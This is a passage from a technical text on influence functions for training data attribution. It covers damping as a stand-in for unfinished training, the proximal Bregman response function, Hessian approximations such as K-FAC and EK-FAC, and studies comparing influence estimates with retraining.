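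## Unfinished training and damping

The lemma gives the response of an infinitely long run, but real runs stop earlier. The response of an unfinished run is close to the influence formula with a small constant added to every curvature. Practitioners already add such a constant, called damping, to make the Hessian easier to invert.

### The response at time T

Suppose gradient flow starts at a minimum of a quadratic loss. The run for ε = 0 stays where it is, so the Hessian and the example's gradient never change, and the earlier solution of the response equation applies. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the response at time T is the gradient's component multiplied by

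(1 − e^(−λT))/λ,

or by T if λ is zero. When λT is small, this finite-time factor is about T, because the curvature has hardly begun to oppose the example's push. When λT is large, the factor is about 1/λ, as in the influence formula.

A damped influence function uses 1/(λ + α) instead, where α is the damping constant, which most papers call λ. If we set α = 1/T, the damped factor is also about T for small curvatures and about 1/λ for large ones. It never exceeds the finite-time factor, because e^x is at least 1 + x for any x, and it falls short by at most 23%, when λT is about 1.8. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* derives this choice of α for gradient descent, where T is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

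The table compares the factors for T = 100.

| Curvature | Finite time | Damped, α = 0.01 | Pseudoinverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 63.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

### The jump at zero curvature

The last two rows contain the pseudoinverse's jump at zero curvature. The other two factors change smoothly and never exceed 100.

If the column-space condition holds, the last row is not a problem, because each of its factors multiplies zero. For the same reason, the damped formula tends to H⁺g as T grows, in agreement with the lemma. But the condition doesn't help when the curvature is 0.0001.

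A computer can't reliably distinguish tiny eigenvalues from zero, so anyone who computes a pseudoinverse has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the largest curvature is 1 and we treat everything below 0.0001 as zero, the relative cut-off that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used on Concrete. The pseudoinverse then multiplies a gradient component by 9,091 if its curvature is 0.00011 and by 0 if its curvature is 0.00009. A training run of length 100 multiplies both components by about 99.5. A trained network can have many eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off, so the choice of cut-off could affect which examples appear influential.

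Damping can still give the wrong sign when the curvature is negative. If λ is −0.02, the finite-time factor at T = 100 is 319, but the damped factor with α = 0.01 is −100. Many methods avoid this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

### Three reasons for a damping term

Weight decay is another reason, besides early stopping, to add a constant to the curvature. If the training loss includes the penalty ½α(θ_1² + θ_2² + …), every eigenvalue of its Hessian is larger by α, so leaving α out would be a mistake. A third reason is to find how the parameters would change if they had to stay close to their current values. The constant then comes from a penalty on the distance from those values, although nobody trains with this penalty.

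These three give different answers even for the same α. One example is the earlier mean of 1, 2 and 9, where the curvature is 1, with α = 1.

| Source of damping | Trained θ | Response to downweighting the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −5 |
| Stopping at T = 1 after starting from 4 | 4 | −3.16 |
| Weight decay, ½θ² | 2 | −3.5 |
| Penalty for leaving 4, ½(θ − 4)² | 4 | −2.5 |

Weight decay moves the trained θ to 2. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is −7 there, and dividing it by 1 + 1 gives −3.5. A penalty on θ's distance from 4 leaves the trained θ at 4, so the gradient is still −5. The damped formula at θ = 4 is exact only for this second penalty.

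A single run can involve both early stopping and weight decay. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes a small classifier trained on about 6,000 MNIST images for 20 passes, in batches of 64. The step size was 0.03 and the momentum 0.9, which together act like a step size of 0.3. That makes T about 560 and 1/T about 0.0018, and the weight decay was 0.001. In a direction where the loss itself is flat, early stopping alone would limit the factor to about 560 and weight decay alone would limit it to 1,000, but together they limit it to about 430.

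### The proximal Bregman response function

The penalty for moving away from the current parameters doesn't hold them in place if training hasn't converged. The gradient of the training loss is then nonzero, so the parameters would move even if we left every example's weight unchanged. Continuing to train without example k would therefore mix the effect of removing it with the effect of training for longer.

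Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, solve this by replacing the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimise. Let θ_s be those parameters and f_n(θ) the model's output on example n. Treat the loss ℓ_n as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence of example n is the loss minus its tangent at the current output:

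D_n(θ) = ℓ_n(f_n(θ)) − ℓ_n(f_n(θ_s)) − ∇ℓ_n(f_n(θ_s))·(f_n(θ) − f_n(θ_s)).

A convex function never falls below its tangent, and both squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output. D_n is therefore never negative, and it is zero at θ_s. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N)(D_1(θ) + … + D_N(θ)) − εℓ_k(θ) + ½α‖θ − θ_s‖².

The first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data, and the last penalizes changes to its parameters. The middle term rewards a higher loss on example k. For half the squared error, D_n is ½(f_n(θ) − f_n(θ_s))², which doesn't depend on the original label. The first term therefore trains the model to reproduce its own predictions at θ_s. The same holds for cross-entropy.

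At ε = 0 the minimum is θ_s, whether or not training converged. To find the response, we need the second derivatives of D_n there. By the chain rule, they have a part from the curvature of the loss and a part from the curvature of the network's output. The second part is multiplied by the slope of D_n with respect to the output, which is zero at θ_s. What remains, averaged over the examples, is the Gauss–Newton matrix G, and the response is

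(G + αI)⁻¹∇ℓ_k(θ_s).

Many practitioners already use this formula for networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also notes that the two usual changes to the classical formula, damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix, give the exact influence for the PBRF.

However, the PBRF differs from retraining. Suppose a run on 1, 2 and 9 starts at θ = 0 and stops at θ = 3, before reaching the mean of 4. Here are several ways to define the effect of removing the 9, with α = 0.

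| Procedure | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Retrain from 0 for the same time without the 9 | −2.10 |
| Continue from 3 to convergence without the 9 | −1.5 |
| The same, minus the change from continuing with all three numbers | −2.5 |
| PBRF | −3 |
| Influence function at θ = 3 | −2 |

Continuing without the 9 takes θ from 3 to 1.5, but continuing with all three numbers would have raised it to 4, so the difference between the two final values is −2.5. The influence function is a linear approximation to the PBRF. It happens to come closest to the result of retraining here, but it wasn't derived to predict that result.

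### Measuring the gap to retraining

Bae and colleagues split the difference between leave-one-out retraining and a practical influence estimate into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from θ_s, both without the example.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty for leaving θ_s.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term.
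- The linearisation error comes from approximating the PBRF with a linear function of ε.
- The solver error comes from computing the linear approximation inexactly.

For each network, they repeated the whole sequence for each of 20 randomly chosen training examples. If the original run lasted K passes over the data, the cold-start run lasted 1.5K passes and each run from θ_s lasted a further 0.5K. They measured each part as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data.

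| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

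Distances in different rows aren't comparable, because the models have different kinds of output. For logistic regression, all five parts rounded to zero. For the networks, the linearisation and solver errors were much smaller than the largest gaps. Most of the disagreement with retraining therefore arose because influence functions estimate a different quantity, and little came from poor approximation. But the sum of the five parts is an upper bound on the total difference, since changes in opposite directions can cancel.

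The small solver error also depends on their having measured training outputs rather than parameters. Their solver, LiSSA, sums the same truncated series as a warm-started run of gradient descent. For the small networks, they used 5,000 terms and a step between 1/500 and 1/10, equivalent to a T between 10 and 500. Truncating the series therefore damped flat directions more than their explicit α of 0.001 did. Flat directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix barely affect training outputs, so this test could miss large errors in the parameters.

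Bae and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF was 0.52 for one network and between 0.76 and 0.99 for the others. The estimates' correlation with cold-start retraining was between −0.08 and 0.12. The cold-start result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks, because with 20 removals a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, even before accounting for training noise. The estimates could correlate poorly with these retraining results and still predict the average over many runs.

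In further experiments with a small network on MNIST, training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. Increasing the damping α reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. More damping can therefore bring an influence estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearisation error.

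The PBRF has become a common target for influence estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to explain what the scores approximate when a model hasn't converged, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates predictions for groups of examples against the full nonlinear PBRF rather than against retraining. The PBRF can also help find mislabelled data. When Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST training images, it ranked over 80% of the mislabelled images in the top 20% to check. But agreement with the PBRF mainly tests the linear approximation and the solver, and doesn't show whether removing an example before training would have had the predicted effect.

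### SOURCE: splitting a run into segments

To predict retraining, we can keep the finite-time factor instead of replacing it with damping. The factor assumes constant curvature, which is a poor assumption for a whole run. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides training into a few segments and gives each one a fixed Hessian and a fixed example gradient, both averaged over saved checkpoints. It also treats the randomness at different steps as independent.

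Each segment does two things to the response. It adds the finite-time factor times the example's gradient, and it multiplies whatever response earlier segments produced by e^(−λT) along each eigenvector. For two segments,

r = e^(−H₂T₂)r₁ + r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the responses that each segment would produce alone, and e^(−H₂T₂) applies the shrinking factor to every eigenvalue of H₂.

This allows SOURCE to handle training in stages. Suppose the model sees an example only in a first stage of length 100, and then trains on other data for a time of 50. The example's gradient is 1 along each of two directions, which have curvatures of 1 and 0.001 in both stages. At the end of the first stage, the responses along these directions are 1 and 95.2. The second stage shrinks the first response to almost zero and the second to 90.5. A standard influence function can't capture this difference, because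 it uses only the final parameters and treats the two datasets as one.

The researchers tested SOURCE with six checkpoints and three segments, and scored it with the linear datamodelling score (LDS) on random halves of the training data. The scores on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier were as follows:

| Method | One trained model | Average over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
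| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one model did about as well as the influence function with ten models. HYDRA sets the Hessian to zero when it differentiates through training, which amounts to using a factor of T in every direction. Its low score suggests that the curvature matters. The faster version of SOURCE averages the parameters in each segment and computes one Hessian and one gradient there. It takes about three times as much compute as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation, and the full version takes about six times as much.

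Damping may explain some of SOURCE's lead over influence functions. The influence functions in this comparison used an α of only 10⁻⁸, to match TRAK, which uses no damping. Damping of α approximates a training run of length 1/α, so this value corresponds to a length of 100 million, whereas the actual run had a length of about 560. An α near 1/560 would have made the comparison fairer. The closest available comparison is SOURCE with a single segment, which the researchers found could be effective, although three segments usually did better.

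The clearest evidence for the finite-time factor comes from linear models, where the loss is convex and several other complications are absent. After three passes over the data, single-segment SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions for linear and logistic regression. The gap narrowed as training continued, as the formula predicts. For networks trained for only three passes on data with 30% corrupted labels, influence functions did worse than TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities at saved checkpoints, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well when researchers trained a model on two datasets in turn and attributed its final behaviour to the first. The main exception was a CIFAR-10 classifier, where another method had a higher LDS when the researchers averaged over ten models.

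All the methods scored much lower on networks when retraining omitted only one example. But influence functions predicted single removals well at the exact minimum of a linear model. This supports the view that training noise, more than the size of the change, makes single removals hard to test in networks.

SOURCE needs checkpoints, step sizes and other training details that a model's publisher may not release. The SOURCE paper also warns that the Hessian and gradients may change drastically while a large transformer is pretraining. Dividing training into more segments could help, but each one adds computation.

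### Further training as a standard

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no checkpoints and can't repeat the original run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for this situation in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They continue training from the final parameters, once with all the data and once without example k, and average the difference between the two results over many random seeds. This procedure gave the −2.5 in the earlier table.

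Bae and colleagues had tried a version of the subtraction without the averaging. On four datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.05 to 0.44 with the change in test loss after further training without the example. Subtracting the effect of further training on all the data raised the correlations to between 0.52 and 0.92. Correlations with the PBRF were higher still, from 0.85 to 0.98. But Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's unusual objective was designed to resemble influence functions, whereas further training uses an ordinary loss.

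Their analysis also adds a correction for models that haven't converged. Let Δ be the estimated parameter change from further training on all the data. The response is then approximately

(H + αI)⁻¹(∇ℓ_k + ∇²ℓ_kΔ),

with all the derivatives taken at the current parameters. The expression in the second bracket estimates the example's gradient at the point to which further training would lead. For the model that stopped at 3, Δ is 1 and the bracket is −6 + 1 = −5, the gradient at the true minimum of 4. Existing methods leave out the correction, and so did Wei and colleagues in their experiments. The formula also requires α to be larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, which rules out the earlier case with the wrong sign.

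They tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a film review dataset. For each dataset they left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, with 100 seeds for each. They compared the predicted and measured effects by cosine similarity, which ignores scale. To measure each effect, they subtracted the average result of all the leave-one-out runs, because subtracting the result of the full-data run left a bias on some datasets.

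The simplest method, a dot product between the two gradients, started with some of the highest similarities but became less accurate as further training continued. Influence functions computed with an iterative solver stayed stable or improved, but never matched the dot product's peak. This surprised Wei and colleagues, because influence functions usually do better in tests based on retraining.

The finite-time factor explains part of the pattern. After a short period of further training, it is about T in every direction, so the response is nearly proportional to the example's gradient and the dot product is accurate. Later, the response levels off in steep directions but keeps growing in shallow ones, which the dot product can't capture. A damped influence function with a fixed α suits one length of training best. Wei and colleagues used 0.01 for their iterative solvers because it worked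 better than 0.001, and they suggest that varying α could combine the strengths of both kinds of method.

A poorly matched α doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the influence functions' similarities were lower than the dot product's peak at every length tested. All the methods had much lower similarities on the image and text models than on the tabular data. Using the true Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix made the results worse. Averaging over more seeds improved the agreement, mostly over the first 10 or 20, so noise in the standard also reduced the agreement.

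Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is appropriate. They also distinguish a finished model's sensitivity to an example from that example's contribution to the model. The earlier model that fits its two examples exactly has zero sensitivity to the second example, even though θ₂ would have stayed at its starting value without that example.

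## Approximating the Hessian in large networks

The influence formula multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. The small network trained on Concrete had a Hessian with 23 million entries. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries and take up about 11 billion terabytes. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, inverting this Hessian would take more than four million years.

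### Multiplying by a matrix without forming it

We need only the Hessian's products with particular vectors, not the full matrix. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. To compute it, we take the dot product ∇L·v, a single number, and differentiate it with respect to the parameters while holding v fixed. For L = θ₁²θ₂ at the point (1, 3), with v = (1, 1), the dot product is 2θ₁θ₂ + θ₁². Its gradient is (2θ₂ + 2θ₁, 2θ₁) = (8, 2), the same as multiplying v by the Hessian, whose rows are (6, 2) and (2, 0). Computing Hv this way takes a small multiple of the time needed for one gradient, and memory use grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

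An iterative solver can build the answer from such products. To find x = (H + αI)⁻¹∇m, where α is the damping constant, start from x = 0 and repeat

x ← x + η(∇m − (H + αI)x).

When the expression in brackets is zero, x is the solution. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η(λ + α). The step size η must be small enough for the steepest direction, which slows progress in the shallow ones. If λ + α is 1 in the steepest direction and 0.001 in the shallowest, a step size of 1 solves the steepest direction in one step but needs about 3,000 steps to get within 5% of the answer in the shallowest. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, reduces the computation per step by computing the product on a random batch of data, but it still often needs thousands of steps for each test question.

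If λ + α is negative, the error grows at every step and the solver diverges. We could raise α above the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, but in a large language model α would then be much larger than most of the positive eigenvalues. Practitioners usually avoid the problem by using the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The loss on example n depends on the parameters only through the model's outputs f_n(θ). Let J_n be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. Let s_n and C_n be the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. By the chain rule, ∇ℓ_n = J_nᵀs_n, and differentiating again gives

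∇²ℓ_n = J_nᵀC_nJ_n + the sum over outputs j of s_{n,j}∇²f_{n,j}.

The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the average of J_nᵀC_nJ_n over the training examples. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For any vector v, v·Gv is the average of (J_nv)·C_n(J_nv). If the loss is convex in the outputs, none of these terms is negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues.

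The earlier model that predicts uv, with labels 1 and 3, shows how much the dropped term can matter. At u = v = ½, G has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, while the Hessian has eigenvalues 1.75 and −1.25. At the minimum (2, 1), the two matrices are equal because the model's errors of 1 and −1 cancel in the dropped term, even though it fits neither label. The term also vanishes if the model fits every example perfectly or if its outputs are linear in the parameters. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes that the outputs of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer, so the dropped term affects only the entries of the Hessian that link different layers.

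### Why the column-space condition holds for G

The lemma for gradient flow requires each example's gradient to lie in the column space of the Hessian. If we use G instead, this condition holds whenever every C_n is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction of the output space.

To prove it, take any v in the null space of G. Then v·Gv = 0, so the average of (J_nv)·C_n(J_nv) is zero. None of the terms is negative, so each must be zero. Since C_n is positive definite, J_nv = 0 for every n. Therefore

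∇ℓ_n·v = s_n·(J_nv) = 0.

Each training gradient is perpendicular to the whole null space of G. Because G is symmetric, the gradient lies in its column space.

Strict convexity isn't quite enough, although it is usually given as the condition. The loss f⁴/4 − f is strictly convex, but at f = 0 it has a slope of −1 and no curvature, so the gradient could have a component that G sends to zero. Strict convexity isn't necessary either. Cross-entropy isn't strictly convex in a classifier's outputs, because adding the same constant to every output leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The conclusion still holds because this is the only direction that C_n sends to zero and the entries of s_n sum to zero, so s_n·(J_nv) is still zero.

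None of this shows that the true Hessian meets the condition. In the earlier model that predicts cos θ and sin θ when both labels are 0, the average loss is constant, so the Hessian is zero, but G is ½ everywhere. At θ = π/4 the gradient of the first example's loss is −½, so the formula with G gives a response of −1. The true response is −t/2, which has no finite limit. Replacing H with G therefore gives a finite answer where none exists, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

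### Kronecker factors

G has as many entries as the Hessian, so a large network needs a further approximation. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, first zeroes out every entry of G that links two different layers. This leaves one block per layer, and we can invert the blocks separately.

Consider a linear layer with p inputs and q outputs and no bias. Let a be its input vector and b the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The weight from input j to output i has the gradient b_i a_j. For squared error and cross-entropy, G is the average product of such gradients, provided that we compute them with labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the training labels. The entry of G for the weights from j to i and from l to k is therefore the average of a_j a_l b_i b_k. K-FAC replaces it with

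(average of a_j a_l) × (average of b_i b_k).

This approximation would be exact if a and b were independent. Under it, the block depends on only two small matrices, A, the average of aaᵀ, and B, the average of bbᵀ. To multiply a vector by the inverse of the block, we arrange the vector as a q × p matrix V and compute B⁻¹VA⁻¹.

One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs.

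| What we store for this layer | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The weights | 2.4 million |
| The full block of G | 5.6 trillion |
| A and B (K-FAC) | 10.0 million |
| A, B and corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 12.4 million |

The independence assumption can badly distort the curvature estimate. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a and b are both 2 on half the data and both 0 on the rest. The average of a²b² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the averages of a² and b², which are both 2, and gets 4. If b is instead 2 when a is 0 and 0 when a is 2, the true value is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

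EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly. In the one-weight example, this recovers 8 and 0 exactly. In larger layers it corrects the sizes of the curvatures but not their directions, since the true eigenvectors generally don't have K-FAC's product form. Damping is easy to include because EK-FAC stores the eigenvalues explicitly.

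Hong and colleagues tested the separate approximations on small networks trained to classify 8 × 8 images of digits. Better approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. The correction may matter less in other settings. *Under the Influence* (2026) applied both methods to compressed gradients from language models, found no clear benefit from EK-FAC, and used plain K-FAC.

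### Up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers and embeddings as fixed. For the largest models, they also split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks to save memory.

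Language models complicate the derivation because a layer applies the same weights to every token of a text, so the gradient is a sum over tokens. The curvature is T times that of one token if the contributions of the T tokens are independent and average zero, but T² times if they are identical. The researchers fitted A and B as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the full summed gradients.

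EK-FAC's influence estimates correlated with the proximal Bregman response function, the modified training objective from the previous section, about as well as LiSSA's did, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. With ten test questions, EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA, because it needs fitting only once per model. The largest model in this comparison had 810 million parameters, so the approximation's accuracy at 52 billion is untested.

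Once the inverse took little compute, the bottleneck became computing the gradients of the training texts. Doing this for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. The researchers therefore searched only a fraction of the corpus, typically about 10 million sequences, and processed many questions in a single pass. They had to hold the vectors (G + αI)⁻¹∇m for all the questions in memory at once, so they approximated each layer's part of each vector by a rank-32 matrix, which barely changed the scores.

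### Storing compressed gradients

Storing the training gradients avoids recomputing them for every new query. Full gradients are too large to store, but multiplying them by a random matrix compresses them while roughly preserving their dot products. Park and colleagues' TRAK uses this kind of projection.

Compressing the GPT-2 layer's gradient to 147,456 numbers would take a random matrix with 348 billion entries. A later method, LoGRA, leaves the gradient as a 3,072 × 768 matrix and multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side. Shrinking each dimension by a factor of four gives a 768 × 192 matrix, which also has 147,456 entries. The two random matrices together have only 2.5 million entries.

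The compressed gradients of a large training set still fill many disks, and the curvature matrix for this one layer would take up 87 gigabytes. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduce both with low-rank approximations. They replace each compressed gradient matrix with the product of a column and a row, or a sum of a few such products. With a single product, the layer's gradient takes 960 numbers instead of 147,456. To approximate the curvature, they find the r directions in which the training gradients are largest. The approximate inverse multiplies a vector's component along each of these directions by 1/(σ² + α), where σ² is the curvature in that direction, and multiplies everything outside them by 1/α. This treats the remaining directions as having zero curvature but, unlike a pseudoinverse, doesn't discard them.

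Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small with 232,585 training sequences and 487 test questions. The table gives the LDS, the storage and the time needed to answer all the questions.

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |
| LoGRA, larger | 0.31 | 575 | 211 s |
| LoGRA, smaller | 0.21 | 144 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, 32 products per gradient | 0.34 | 511 | 287 s |
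| LoRIF, one product per gradient | 0.21 | 17 | 26 s |
| LoRIF's curvature with uncompressed matrices | 0.39 | 2,298 | 1,548 s |

EK-FAC is slow here because it recomputes every training gradient. The last row comes close to EK-FAC's score, which suggests that simplifying the curvature reduces accuracy only slightly. It also suggests that most of LoRIF's loss of accuracy comes from compressing the individual gradients. This makes sense because a single product captures only 30–38% of the squared size of a typical projected gradient in this model. Still, for a fixed amount of storage, keeping a crude version of a large projected gradient worked better than keeping an accurate version of a small one.

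Li and colleagues also ran the method on a much larger model, Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Indexing 3.8 million fine-tuning examples took 186 to 200 hours on two high-end processors, after which processing 1,000 questions took 4 to 14 minutes. Retraining such a model many times would be too expensive, so they took one further training step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much it raised the probability of the model's answer. The increase was up to 2.2 times as large as with LoGRA, although a single extra step is a much weaker test than retraining.

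Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found that rounding each number to fewer bits compressed the gradients of image generators much better than a low-rank approximation did. They also argue against building the curvature matrix from the gradients for the actual training labels, which is what LoRIF does. This matrix, called the empirical Fisher, shrinks as the model's errors shrink, even if the Hessian stays the same. In the model that predicts uv, changing the labels from 1 and 3 to 1.9 and 2.1 leaves the Hessian at (2, 1) unchanged but makes the empirical Fisher 100 times smaller. However, each training gradient still lies in the empirical Fisher's column space, as it does in G's, because the empirical Fisher is an average of the gradients' outer products with themselves.

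### How much a better inverse helps

EK-FAC gives a fast but biased answer, and more computation can't improve it. An iterative solver approaches the exact answer for the damped G, but slowly. ASTRA, the method in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combines them. If K is EK-FAC's approximation of G, each step is

x ← x + η(K + αI)⁻¹(∇m − (G + αI)x).

Starting from x = 0 with η = 1, the first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer. Later steps correct it using products with G itself, estimated on random batches. Errors in K affect only how fast x converges, because x stops changing only when (G + αI)x = ∇m.

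Suppose K + αI is twice as large as G + αI in every direction. With η = 1, each step halves the error in both steep and shallow directions, and ten steps leave about 0.1% of it. If K + αI is instead half as large as G + αI, the error flips sign at every step without shrinking, so η must be smaller. In practice, ASTRA took 200 to 300 steps per test question, while the plain solver was still making slow progress and was very sensitive to the step size.

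The researchers compared ASTRA with EK-FAC at the same damping, so any difference in LDS comes from the accuracy of the inverse. ASTRA scored higher in almost every setting and reached around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging over several trained models often raised these scores to 0.6. The largest gain was on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, for example that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. The largest model in these tests was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences, so we don't know how much a better inverse would help with a model of billions of parameters.

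In a further experiment on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to keep only the part of x in directions above a given curvature. Removing the low-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. As the solver ran, the scores kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, because the low-curvature ones were still improving. This may also explain why EK-FAC matched LiSSA in the earlier check on language models. Stopping LiSSA early damps these same low-curvature directions, so LiSSA may have been a weak standard of comparison.

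A better inverse doesn't remove the other sources of error. On Fashion-MNIST, ASTRA's advantage was much clearer after averaging over several models, which suggests that randomness in training had been hiding it. Noise in the retraining results probably doesn't explain why the best scores stop near 0.6, since for the image classifiers the researchers averaged 50 runs for each subset. With as much noise as Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would still reach a correlation of about 0.97. Much of the remaining gap must come from the influence formula itself, from using G in place of the Hessian, or from adding up the effects of thousands of removals.

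## How well influence scores predict retraining

The best linear datamodelling scores (LDS) in the last section, around 0.5 to 0.6, came from removing half the training data at a time. In an earlier study that removed single examples, influence functions often failed on deep networks.

### Single removals

Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the actual effects of removing examples, for networks of increasing size, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They measured each effect by continuing to train the finished model without the example, for 5% to 12.5% of the original number of steps. They found that retraining from scratch gave similar results, although Bae and colleagues later measured large differences between the two procedures.

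Basu and colleagues' smallest network classified iris flowers from a dataset of 150, and they could invert its Hessian exactly. With weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they added a damping constant of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest curvature grew with depth, which they suggest made the linear approximation worse.

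The experiments on image classifiers used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations between the influence scores and the retraining results, with deeper networks in the lower rows.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
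| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With 40 images, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so the individual entries are rough. The decline with depth is fairly clear, but the benefit of weight decay isn't, since it helped every network on MNIST but hurt three of the five on CIFAR-10. Correlations were usually lower still for a test image with a typical loss.

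On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted these measurements. When they continued training on all the photographs for the same two passes, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. If such changes vary from run to run, the variation can easily be larger than the effect of one photograph in 1.2 million.

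### How much noise can explain

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this point about training in general. If the standard deviation between runs is ten times that of the effects we want to measure, the earlier formula for training noise implies that even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.10 using one run per removal, 0.71 using 100 and 0.95 using 1,000.

Noise could also explain another of Basu and colleagues' results. For the small convolutional network, influence functions predicted the effects of the most influential images well, but did much worse on images with low scores, whose smaller effects are easier for noise to hide. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also argue that the way researchers validated influence functions may have caused the apparent fragility.

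Noise from random seeds seems to explain only part of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining. Averaging scores over seeds helped Mlodozeniec and colleagues choose CIFAR-10 images to remove, but they removed 5,000 at a time, so they didn't check whether averaged scores match the average effects of single removals. Wei and colleagues came closer to checking this, but even with 100 seeds for each removal, agreement was much lower for image and text models than for tabular data.

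Random batches can't explain the iris result, because Basu and colleagues trained that network on the whole dataset at every step and started each continuation from the same parameters. One possible cause is a poor match between the damping and the length of retraining. Damping of 0.001 approximates a run of length 1,000, and 7,500 steps match that length only if the step size is about 0.13. Another possible cause is that one flower is a large share of such a small dataset, so removing it may have a very different effect from slightly reducing its weight.

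Influence estimates can also become less accurate as training continues, even when training is deterministic. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) attributes this to the parameters of the original and altered runs moving apart.

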